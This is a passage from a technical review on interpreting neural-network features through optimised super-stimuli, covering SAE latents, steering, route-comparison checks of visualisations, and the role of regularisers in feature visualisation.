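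But Prieto and colleagues also note that this kind of interference fits the correlations in the training data, and matches the signal less well on inputs with different correlations. A super-stimulus is often such an input. The network learned to handle a list of twelve months, but the combination of words that an optimiser finds may never have appeared in its training data. The networks that Prieto and colleagues studied are also much simpler than language models, and Stevinson and colleagues say it is an open question whether real networks mostly suppress interference or use it.

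### What a better dictionary could change

Part of the interference may come from the SAE's dictionary rather than the model, in which case a better SAE could remove it. An SAE's encoder weights don't have to point in the same direction as the feature they detect. In the invented example, the encoder could use weights that are perpendicular to all forty other features and still give an activation of 10 when the concept has strength 10. The forty features would then add nothing to the activation, however strong they were.

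The new weights would have to be about 1.3 times as long, however, so they could pick up more from features outside the forty. Superposition also means that an encoder usually can't be perpendicular to every other feature. SAEs are trained on natural text, so training mostly favours weights that avoid the interference found there, and gives little protection against combinations that only an optimiser produces. Small changes to an input can shift an SAE's readings a lot while barely affecting the language model itself.

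A larger dictionary might separate features that a smaller one merges, and switching to a different SAE design can also reveal some concepts and hide others. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design builds in assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts, and fails to recover concepts that don't fit them. A super-stimulus that looks like interference in one dictionary might therefore have a clear meaning in another.

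A post by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raises a more basic problem. Methods that study one layer's activations in isolation may find features that describe the statistics of the activations but are not the ones the model uses. The post's example is a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents would learn one for each kind of object, because then only one latent has to be active at a time instead of two.

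The post suggests using information from other layers, or from the model's weights, to find the features the model actually uses. Without that information, a researcher could find a perfect super-stimulus for the "blue square" latent, with no interference from the other three latents, and still not learn that the model treats blueness and squareness as separate features.

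## The view that a feature's meaning changes with its activation level

A feature may activate strongly on one kind of input and weakly on others. Both views so far assume instead that it has one meaning, which a super-stimulus either reveals or obscures. If the meaning does change with activation level, a label based on the inputs that activate the feature most would fit only its highest activations. A super-stimulus pushes the activation higher still, so it would be a poor guide to the weaker activations that make up most of the feature's activity on ordinary data.

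### Two neurons in Pythia-12B

The Pythia-12B neuron for phrases such as "for example" (neuron 5 in layer 10) shows this pattern. Thompson and colleagues found that activations above about 5 almost always came from phrases related to examples. Many other prompts produced activations up to about 5, but Thompson and colleagues don't describe what those prompts had in common. If ordinary text activates the neuron up to roughly 6, as estimated earlier, the label fits only about the top sixth of its natural range.

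Optimised prompts go well beyond that range, but they still end in the same kind of phrase:

| End of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "(i.e" | 5.37 | 4.95 |
| "ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| "(so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| "example," | 10.16 | 8.16 |

Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases and that the optimiser raises the activation by combining them, as in "ie example, if". Some of these combinations would be very hard to find in a corpus. But this can't be the whole explanation, because two of the prompts end in "so for example" and their activations differ by 2.8. The earlier words must account for the difference.

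These prompts give no evidence that the meaning changes again between activations of 5 and 10. For this neuron, super-stimuli are a fair guide to what activations above 5 mean, but not to what lower activations mean.

Neuron 1000 in layer 3, which Thompson and colleagues couldn't interpret, has no such threshold. Its meaning stays mixed even at its highest activations, so a high activation doesn't guarantee a single meaning. Thompson and colleagues examined only these two neurons closely, and their work doesn't show which pattern is more common.

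### How much weak activations matter

Work on image classifiers had already raised doubts about labels based only on the strongest inputs. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of the classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the effect on the network's accuracy and loss for every photograph in a test set. They then calculated how much of a neuron's total effect came from the photographs that activated it most:

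$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I_i|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of photographs, $I_i$ is the neuron's effect on the photograph with the $i$-th highest activation, and $\beta$ is the fraction of photographs counted, starting from the highest activation. One popular labelling method uses only the top 15 photographs, or 0.03% of the set. On average, these accounted for 0.26% of a neuron's effect, while the top 10% accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%. The average effect was more than eight times as large for the top 15 as for the whole set, but 15 photographs were too few to make up much of the total.

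Inputs that activated a neuron weakly sometimes showed a different subject from those that activated it strongly. One neuron activated strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. Another responded to birds at every activation level, but the kind of bird varied with the level.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives a rough estimate of how common such mixtures are in image networks. Earlier researchers had found that 31% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts in their highest activation range. An inspection of 128 randomly chosen units across all their ranges found that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts in at least one range. Some increase was inevitable, since checking more ranges gives each unit more chances to count as mixed.

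In language models, a neuron's main concept may not even be at the top of its range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded neurons' activations on texts from known categories, such as sports or business news. For each category $c$, the activations of a neuron roughly followed a bell curve, so they assigned the category a range:

$$[\mu_c - \tau\sigma_c,\ \mu_c + \tau\sigma_c]$$

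The mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ come from the neuron's activations on that category, and $\tau$ sets the width of the range. With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a $\tau$ of 2, the range would be 1 to 3.

One neuron in Llama 3.2 3B mostly represented science and technology. Texts that activated it near the middle of its range were about microchips, while those near the top mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi. If the trend continued, a super-stimulus for this neuron would be a worse example of its main concept than a text from the middle of the range. But Haider and colleagues illustrate each level with only three texts, and the activation curves for different categories overlapped heavily in many neurons, especially those less important to the categories.

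### SAE latents at different activation levels

Researchers designed SAEs to separate the concepts that neurons mix, so latents should be more consistent than neurons across activation levels. But in the grading of Claude 3 Sonnet's latents described earlier, labels fitted weak activations less well than strong ones. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, only some of which would amount to a change of meaning. The activation level may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. A latent may activate strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas. The label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low levels, or the SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly. Interference from overlapping directions could also produce weak activations.

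*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested latents at each activation level without using labels. They trained SAEs on the small language model SmolLM2 135M and divided each latent's activations into deciles. In each trial, a person or a language model saw four texts from one decile and one "intruder" that didn't activate the latent, and tried to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 78% in the highest deciles. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the low deciles, so weak activations can be meaningful too.

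They then changed the test so that all five texts activated the latent but the intruder came from a different activation decile. If a latent only switched on for one concept, nobody could find the intruder except by guessing. When the other four texts came from the top decile and the intruder from the bottom one, the language model Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. With the deciles reversed, it succeeded only about 13% of the time.

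This lopsided result is also hard to explain if latents measure how much of one thing is present, because the two tests should then be equally difficult. It makes sense if strong examples resemble each other and weak ones vary, which would make a weak example easier to spot among strong ones than a strong example among weak ones. That fits a latent whose meaning is clear at high activation and looser at low activation better than one that switches between distinct meanings.

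None of these tests included activations above the dataset maximum. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), by De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, comes closer to such a test. They trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write text that aligns the original model's state with any chosen direction. It wrote eight texts for each SAE latent, and for 30% of the latents, at least one text produced an activation above the corpus peak. An automated labeller wrote worse descriptions of the latents from these texts than from corpus text.

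That is to be expected if extreme inputs represent only the top of a feature's range. However, the generated texts were also less varied than corpus text, and for 11% of latents, none of the eight texts activated the latent. These faults, rather than the high activations, may have made the labels worse.

### Clamping a latent beyond its natural range

Researchers can also make a latent very active without looking for an input. In clamping, they run the model on ordinary text, stop at the SAE's layer, and set the latent to a chosen value, usually a multiple of its dataset maximum. The SAE then rebuilds the state with the new value. As *AxBench* (2025) describes, researchers also add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen latent's contribution changes:

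$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(\alpha\,m_i - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the dataset maximum of latent $i$ and $\alpha$ is the multiple. For an inactive latent with a maximum of 40, clamping with $\alpha = 10$ adds 400 times the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the state. The remaining layers then run as usual.

A super-stimulus can make the same latent very active, but it also changes the rest of the state, because its words pass through all the earlier layers and activate many other latents. Clamping leaves everything else at that layer unchanged, which can produce a combination of activations that no text would produce. Clamped values can also be much higher than those optimisers typically reach. Clamping shows how a very active latent affects the output, but it doesn't show what activates the latent, as a super-stimulus does.

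In some cases, a label based on natural text still fits far above the natural range. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping the transit infrastructure latent to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. Both latents were among those they had picked for being easy to interpret.

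Other features have no visible effect at any strength tried. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested strengths of up to 20 on its scale, and 46% of the features in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model didn't respond, compared with 2.7% in an earlier layer.

Changing a latent's activation can also expose mistakes in labels based on top examples. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, gave vision models a blank white image, added one latent's direction to the internal state, and asked the attached language model to describe the image. One latent was labelled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" based on its top photographs. With the blank image, the language model described dense, thin branches with berries and no bird. But on average, labels from blank images were less accurate than labels from top photographs, and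 combining the two methods gave the best results.

### Labels that fit only some steering strengths

The most detailed evidence that a feature's effect can change with its strength comes from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. Researchers often check a label by strengthening the latent by one typical amount and looking at the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen instead tried a range of strengths in both directions. At every token, they added

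$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + c\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|}$$

where a positive $c$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, whose internal state has an average length of about 1,577 on their prompts, they used strengths from −1000 to 1000.

Their main example is a latent they labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples contained sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each at every strength. For comparison, they tested a latent labelled "humans creating art" on other prompts and counted the answers that used philosophical vocabulary.

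| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI self-disclaimer" latent: answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| "Humans creating art" latent: answers with philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

The art latent behaved much like a single scale, apart from a small drop at the end. Disclaimers became rarer when the other latent was pushed in either direction. If that latent simply produced disclaimers, strengthening it should have kept them at least as common as before. At a strength of 500, the model wrote in a contemplative voice, with sentences such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes one "activation regime" and not the direction's full effect on the output.

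The percentages overstate the Qwen result, because much of the steered text was repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 answers at 500 avoided repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Researchers' usual detectors had flagged none of the 96 steered answers. For another latent, an apparent change of effect was a breakdown in the text, since nearly 89% of the outputs at 1000 were word loops or jumbled tokens.

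Suppressing a feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner case. At a strength of −200, answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while answers written as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as the model's normal output. But because the feature was suppressed, this result doesn't show what happens at very high activations. The two styles also overlapped, since 61.1% of the answers used "we" and still contained a disclaimer.

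Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested random directions, because a large enough push in any direction might disrupt a model. They suppressed three Qwen latents together, including the disclaimer latent, and compared the results with random pushes that distorted the model's state by a similar amount. Suppressing the latents produced meaningless codes instead of content in 7 of 72 answers, such as a tomato soup recipe full of "Vc. 100+". The random pushes did so in only 6 of 2,400. The kind of damage therefore depended on the direction of the push as well as its size. They didn't run this comparison on the identity questions, so it doesn't show that the contemplative voice is specific to the disclaimer latent.

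How often labels fail this way is unknown. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen latents using rules set in advance and found one candidate, which they rejected after reading its outputs. The rules also missed the disclaimer latent. Qwen's text was often repetitive at the strengths that changed its style, so the screen had little chance of finding a clean case. They had also labelled the latents from the models' answers to only 40 prompts, and a broad corpus might have revealed the second style. Because they set the strengths by the length of the state, the results don't show where each latent's natural range ended.

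### What a latent reads and what it writes

A latent's weights offer a way to study its role without choosing an activation level. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each latent as a pair of directions, one that it reads (the encoder's) and one that it writes (the decoder's). They compare both with every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\text{input score} = \mathbf{w}^{enc}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_v, \qquad \text{output score} = \mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)\cdot\mathbf{u}_v$$

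Here $\mathbf{e}_v$ is the token's embedding, $\mathbf{u}_v$ is the weights the model uses to score $v$ as the next token, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before this scoring. Tokens with high input scores tend to activate the latent, and the latent makes tokens with high output scores more likely. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the tokens with the highest output scores are "your" in several spellings and languages.

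About a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma models had a clear group of related output tokens. That share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, and a latent for a broad topic could fail the test and still have a meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, clear input tokens were common in early layers, while clear output tokens became common only in later layers. Other latents seemed to influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. A label based on the inputs that activate a latent most strongly could miss that role.

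Liu and Deng checked these predictions by setting latents to zero on the texts that activated them most. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, removing a latent with clear output tokens changed the score of its top token more than removing a similar-sized latent without clear output tokens did.

The decoder direction also limits how far a latent's meaning can change with its level. A latent writes ten times as much at an activation of 40 as at an activation of 4, but in the same direction. If a higher activation produces a different kind of output, as with the contemplative voice, the change must come from how the later layers respond to the larger input.

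### Replies from the other two views

Someone who thinks super-stimuli show what a feature represents can accept that weak activations are mixed but argue that they matter less. Templeton and colleagues write that the largest activations affect a model's behaviour most and that very weak ones are probably not especially meaningful. They also note that rounding weak activations down to zero can make latents more specific without making the SAE's reconstructions much worse. On this view, the "example" neuron's mixed activity below 5 would be background, and the optimised prompts would show its real role.

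The ResNet-50 results are evidence against this reply for neurons, because most of a neuron's total effect came from outside its top activations. The reply is more convincing for SAE latents if removing their weakest activations changes little. But a label based only on super-stimuli could still be wrong for much of the wide range between the weakest activations and the dataset maximum.

Another reply is to optimise for more than one activation level. Thompson and colleagues suggest searching for varied prompts, including some that produce activations below the maximum. A search could, for instance, look for text that brings the "example" neuron to an activation of 3 instead of 10.

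The geometric view can explain the bands without a change of meaning. If many unrelated features each overlap slightly with the "example" neuron, they could all produce activations below 5, while only phrases about examples go higher in ordinary text. The neuron would then represent the same thing at every level, with more interference at low activations. An optimiser could still raise the activation by combining overlaps, which might explain why the words before "so for example" made such a difference.

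Haider and colleagues found some evidence that a network uses different activation levels for different things. They tried to remove a concept from a model by changing neurons only when their activations fell in that concept's range. This did less harm to other concepts than switching the neurons off completely, by up to 25 percentage points. The result shows that activation level helps to separate concepts in those neurons, but the same result would appear if each neuron mixed several features that usually differ in strength. A similar test for SAE latents could remove only the weak or only the strong activations and compare the effects on the output.

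## Does the network process super-stimuli as it processes natural inputs?

A feature in a late layer gets its activation from units in earlier layers, and two inputs can activate it equally through different earlier units. Suppose a unit for cats usually gets most of its activation from earlier units for paws, whiskers and fur. If an optimised image activates the cat unit through those same units, the image's appearance is a guide to what the cat unit normally responds to. But an image that works through units that photographs of cats leave inactive shows only that the cat unit can also be activated in another way.

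The view that super-stimuli show what a feature represents requires the network to process them in broadly the same way as natural inputs, while the geometric view predicts that the processing differs. If a feature's meaning changes with its activation level, the way the network processes the input might change too as the activation rises. A high activation alone doesn't show whether the processing is the same. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* cautions that, although its optimised image produces a strong predicted response in the brain's face area, the model need not be treating the image as a face in any everyday sense.

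### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) study this question most directly in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first built networks designed to process natural and optimised images along separate routes. In one, an added classifier checks whether the input is a photograph or an optimised image, and the network passes on the signal of a different unit in each case. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut.

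This works because optimised images are easy to recognise, and the added classifier was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues used the method to shuffle the visualisations of the whole last layer of Inception-V1 (also known as GoogLeNet). The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their second method needs no classifier and relies on the gap between natural and optimised activations. They added a component that stays at zero across the range of activations that photographs produce and switches on only above it. Optimised images usually produce activations well above this range, so the added component determines what they look like. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy did not change. Its predictions on 5,878 photographs of objects outside ImageNet's categories also stayed the same.

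A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks was slightly harder to manipulate. Its natural and optimised activations were closer together, and some units responded slightly more to a photograph than to the optimised image. Geirhos and colleagues therefore based the threshold on the 99th percentile of natural activations instead of the maximum, which lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 63.8%.

These manipulations require access to the model, so they provide little evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with. But they show that a unit's behaviour on natural images, however thoroughly tested, doesn't determine its behaviour on super-stimuli, which drive it above its natural range.

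### A layer-by-layer check

Geirhos and colleagues then tested an ordinary Inception-V1. They used units in the last layer, because each has a known category. They picked ten categories at random, made ten visualisations for each, and compared them with photographs that the network had classified correctly. For each pair of images, they took all the activations in a layer and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both images rank the activations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They put the results on a scale with two baselines:

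$$s_\ell = \frac{r_\ell^{\text{vis}} - r_\ell^{\text{diff}}}{r_\ell^{\text{same}} - r_\ell^{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $r_\ell^{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation in layer $\ell$ between visualisations and photographs of the same category, $r_\ell^{\text{same}}$ is the average between two photographs of the same category, and $r_\ell^{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different categories. For example, values of 0.12, 0.30 and 0.10 would give a score of 0.1.

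The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to cat visualisations as to photographs of flowers or pizzas. The score rose in the last third, as expected when the search has maximised a unit at the end of the network. Two other measures of similarity gave the same results. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

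To test whether any unusual image would score badly, the researchers repeated the comparison with two other photograph collections, one of which contained only objects outside ImageNet's categories. Photographs of the same kind of object in these collections still resembled each other far more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, although visualisations may be further from ImageNet than either collection is.

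Super-stimuli could score lower on similarity to natural images and still show what a feature represents, because optimisation is supposed to leave out whatever merely accompanies the cause of the activation. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble each other partly because they contain sky, so a visualisation of an aeroplane without sky would score lower. But the missing sky can't easily explain scores near 0 in the middle layers. If the visualisation kept the wings, it should still resemble photographs of aeroplanes more than photographs of pizza, unless units for wings make up a tiny share of the layer.

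That is possible, because the check counts every activation equally. The largest layer has 802,816 activations (64 detectors at each of 112 × 112 positions), and most may have no influence on the unit in question. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gives an example from ResNet-50. On a photograph of an animal, one unit was strongly active on the background and another on the ears, but only the second influenced a later unit that detects ears. Weighting activations by their influence on the target unit would make the check a better test of the route.

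Natural images also take different routes from one another through the network. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) looked for the connections that a vision model uses to recognise each category. Related categories, such as two breeds of corgi, shared more connections than unrelated ones. But repeated searches for the same category found a common core of connections, plus others that differed each time. A visualisation could share that core and still score low in the check.

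The check is therefore strong evidence that optimised images put most of Inception-V1 into a different state than photographs do. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of image activate the unit through different causes, and it covers only ten categories in one network.

### Inputs that pass the check

The photographs that most activate a unit pass the check because they are natural images, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that they can still mislead. If the added component in their second method switched on at, for example, the 95th percentile of natural activations, it would also control the top photographs. They also cite Nanfack and others, who changed a unit's top photographs without changing its visualisation.

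In an ordinary network, too, a visualisation can pass the test and still mislead. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit detects only grass. A realistic visualisation of cows on grass would pass, but a reader might label the unit "cows".

Some later methods produce images that the network processes more naturally. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph $u_0$ and maximises

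$$a(u) - \lambda\,\|h_\ell(u) - h_\ell(u_0)\|$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list of activations in an early layer. The penalty keeps the network's early processing of the image close to its processing of the photograph. The resulting images scored even higher in a version of the check than photographs of the same category did. This is less strange than it sounds, because a typical example can be closer to every member of a group than the members are to each other. The number 3, for instance, is 2 away from both 1 and 5, which are 4 apart.

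Some of this success is expected, because the penalty directly rewards natural activations in one layer. Without the penalty, the score fell towards that of ordinary visualisations. A strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse scores in later layers. The penalty probably also limits how far the feature's activation can rise, so an image that scores well may no longer be a super-stimulus.

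Görgün and colleagues adjust an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs, rather than maximising an activation. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the resulting images to the intended category, compared with 21.3% of standard Fourier visualisations. In a two-dimensional map of the activations just before the output, standard visualisations of five dog breeds all fell in one spot, away from photographs of real dogs. Such maps distort distances, but the result suggests that optimised images can remain unusual even in late layers.

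### What the highest activation leaves open

In the third part of their study, Geirhos and colleagues ask whether a better optimiser could solve the problem. They assume a perfect optimiser, which finds the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, and reports both activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. They then ask how well anyone could predict the activation $f(x)$ on a new input $x$ from these results.

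A guess halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method can guarantee anything better. For every prediction method $D$ and every function $f$, there is another function $f'$ with the same lowest and highest points for which

$$\max_x\,\big|f'(x) - D(x)\big| \;\geq\; \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

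A simple case shows why. Let the input be a single number between 0 and 1, and compare two small networks:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1), \qquad f_2(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$$

Both have an activation of 0 at $x = 0$, their minimum, and 1 at $x = 1$, their maximum. At $x = 0.5$, however, $f_1$ is still 0 and $f_2$ has already reached 1. Any prediction for that input must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (Each function has a flat stretch, but giving it a very slight slope would hardly change the result.)

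Knowing more about the function usually doesn't help:

| What is known about the function | Can the two points predict its activations? | Can they show whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It never falls, or never rises, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
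| It has a known limit on its slope | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Knowing where a function is lowest and highest may not be enough to identify it, even if it is a weighted sum of two inputs. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the functions $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both reach their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0). But they differ at (1, 1), where $x_1$ is 1 and $1 - x_2$ is 0.

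A slope limit helps by ruling out sudden changes. In the earlier example, $f_1$ and $f_2$ both have a steepest slope of 2. If the slope could not exceed 1, only a straight line could rise from 0 to 1 over that distance, so the two points would determine the function. Geirhos and colleagues therefore suggest building networks with stronger restrictions, such as more linear units. Their study of 84 Inception-V1 units gives preliminary support. People tended to find a unit easier to interpret if the gradient kept a steadier direction over the first steps of the search (a correlation of −0.36 between the change in angle and interpretability). Another measure of linearity showed no such relation.

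Before its ReLU, an SAE latent in a language model is a weighted sum of the model's state, with known weights. The difficulty lies in how that state depends on the text, because the earlier layers that compute it are not limited to weighted sums.

The theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that visualisations usually mislead. In the theorems, errors on every possible input count, including meaningless noise, while most researchers care about natural inputs. A prediction method could also still work well on particular networks, and people have done better than chance in some prediction experiments. Whether training tends to produce functions like $f_1$ and $f_2$ is an open question.

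### Optimised prompts inside language models

For language models, the closest evidence comes from prompts optimised to produce a particular output instead of a high feature activation. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, began with natural prompts and used GCG to find garbled ones with similar effects. They measured the difference between a natural prompt $p^*$ and an optimised one $p$ by

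$$d(p^*, p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\Big]$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are continuations that the model wrote after the natural prompt. A difference of 0 means that the optimised prompt makes these continuations equally likely on average.

They did this for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and for a small model they trained on children's stories. They kept only pairs with a difference of 10 or less, which left 532 to 1,156 pairs for each open model and 2,043 for the story model. A difference of 10 means a typical continuation is about 22,000 times less likely after the optimised prompt. Over 50 tokens, this is a factor of only about 1.2 per token, so the word "similar" is reasonable for long continuations but generous for short ones.

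Melamed and colleagues had the training data for the story model and Pythia-1.4B, and found that the optimised prompts for both used rarer tokens than natural prompts did. Their tokens were also spread more evenly over the vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means that every token is equally common, the optimised prompts scored 0.90 for the story model and 0.93 for Pythia, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for natural prompts. But the optimised prompts weren't pure noise, since the counterpart of a request to construct a web address for a book recommendation site contained "books" and "URL". In both kinds of prompt, a few tokens, mainly nouns and punctuation, had most of the effect.

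Melamed and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states at each layer to tell optimised prompts from natural ones, using only the neurons whose average activations differed most between the two. Accuracy was high even with few neurons, but close to chance when the classifiers had to tell natural prompts from other natural prompts or from random ones. The result for random prompts suggests that the classifiers weren't just detecting odd text. However, their input was the state at the last token, so they may partly have detected differences in how the prompts ended.

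Another test is evidence against a separate route for optimised prompts. Melamed and colleagues set to zero the neurons that best distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones, and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. In most layers the change was about the same for both kinds of prompt, although they had expected it to be larger for optimised ones. These neurons therefore do not matter only for optimised prompts.

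They also converted the state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for paired prompts were similar in early layers, diverged in the middle layers, and converged sharply in the last few. In the base models, the predictions tended to differ more from the start. As in Inception-V1, the similarity at the end is partly due to the search, which selected prompts for their effect on the output.

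*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023), an earlier study, found a clearer separation. It compared human-written and machine-generated prompts for retrieving facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. The language model OPT-350m answered correctly 43.4% of the time with five-token machine prompts and 29.5% of the time with human prompts. The study also measured how far two prompts activated the same units, on a scale from 0 to 100. In OPT-350m and the larger OPT-1.3b, this overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 for prompts of different types.

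Among human prompts in OPT-350m, pairs that activated more of the same units produced the same answer more often (a correlation of 0.66). Between human and five-token machine prompts, the correlation was only 0.01. Two prompts could therefore produce the same answer without activating many of the same units. The overlap in units between human and machine prompts tended to be higher in the larger model, so the difference in how the two types are processed may shrink as models grow.

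Neither study used super-stimuli. Melamed and colleagues matched a natural prompt's whole output, which constrains the model's final state much more than maximising one latent does. A super-stimulus could therefore depart further from natural processing.

### The missing comparison for SAE latents

No published study appears to have run a check like that of Geirhos and colleagues on super-stimuli for SAE latents. Such a check would take a latent in a middle layer and compare the earlier latents that contribute to its activation on optimised text with those that contribute on its top dataset examples. Open tools already supply both the latents and natural examples to compare with, which is partly why Cardoso and colleagues chose to work on SAE latents.

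The closest work on latents is *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which compares which latents of a vision model are active on original images, adversarial images and images with random noise. However, it looks at all the active latents in a layer, not just what contributes to one chosen latent.

The new check would also need a baseline for how much the contributing latents vary between natural texts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) shows one way to get it. For each of 97 entities, it takes five differently worded prompts with the same answer and traces which features contribute to that answer. The overlap between the sets of features was significantly above chance in all four subject areas tested. A common measure of overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard similarity:

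$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two texts each had 30 contributing latents and shared 20, the union would contain 40 and the similarity would be 0.5.

Suppose the top dataset examples for a latent had an average similarity of 0.5 with each other and 0.1 with unrelated texts. A super-stimulus with a similarity of 0.45 to those examples would support the view that it shows what the latent represents. A similarity of 0.12, with many small contributions from unrelated latents, would support the geometric view. Comparing the super-stimulus separately with texts that activate the latent strongly and weakly would test whether the route changes with activation level. A latent with several natural triggers would need a separate comparison for each, because a super-stimulus could closely follow one natural route and still have a low similarity to the average of them all.

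## Where the recognisable content comes from: DeepDream images and readable prompts

Most published super-stimuli contain something a person can recognise, such as a dog's face or a readable phrase, because researchers constrain the search with a regulariser. Without one, the search usually produces fine noise in images and gibberish in text. The recognisable part may be the feature's meaning, which the noise had hidden, or the regulariser may have added it, so a label based on that part could be wrong.

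### How each constraint changes the picture

Nguyen and colleagues compare images that different methods produced for the same CaffeNet neurons, including the one for "bell pepper". The feature stays the same, but its picture changes a great deal:

| Constraint on the search | Typical image |
|---|---|
| None | Fine noise in unnatural colours |
| Blurring, or penalties on extreme pixels or on differences between neighbours | Pieces of the object, scattered over the image |
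| Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale | Clearer patterns with less noise |
| Changes concentrated near the centre, or a start from an average photograph | A somewhat more coherent object |
| Only images that a generator network can produce | A realistic object in natural colours |

The scattered pieces of pepper have two possible explanations. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin. Or it may have learned the whole shape, but a search that changes pixels separately can add another patch of skin more easily than it can arrange one complete pepper.

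Nguyen and colleagues also give an equation that separates the influence of the network from that of the constraint:

$$u_{s+1} = u_s + \epsilon_1\,\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid u_s)}{\partial u_s} + \epsilon_2\,\frac{\partial \log p(u_s)}{\partial u_s} + \text{noise}$$

Here $p(y\mid u)$ is the probability the network gives to category $y$ for the image $u$. The prior, $p(u)$, is an assumption about which images are likely in general. The constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the weights of these two terms, and the random noise makes the results more varied. In an unregularised search, $\epsilon_2$ is zero.

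If changing some part of the image has no effect on $p(y\mid u)$, the first term is zero there and the prior alone determines what appears. Suppose a neuron responds only to beaks and the prior comes from photographs of birds. The search will add a beak because of the neuron, and probably a body, a branch and some sky because of the prior.

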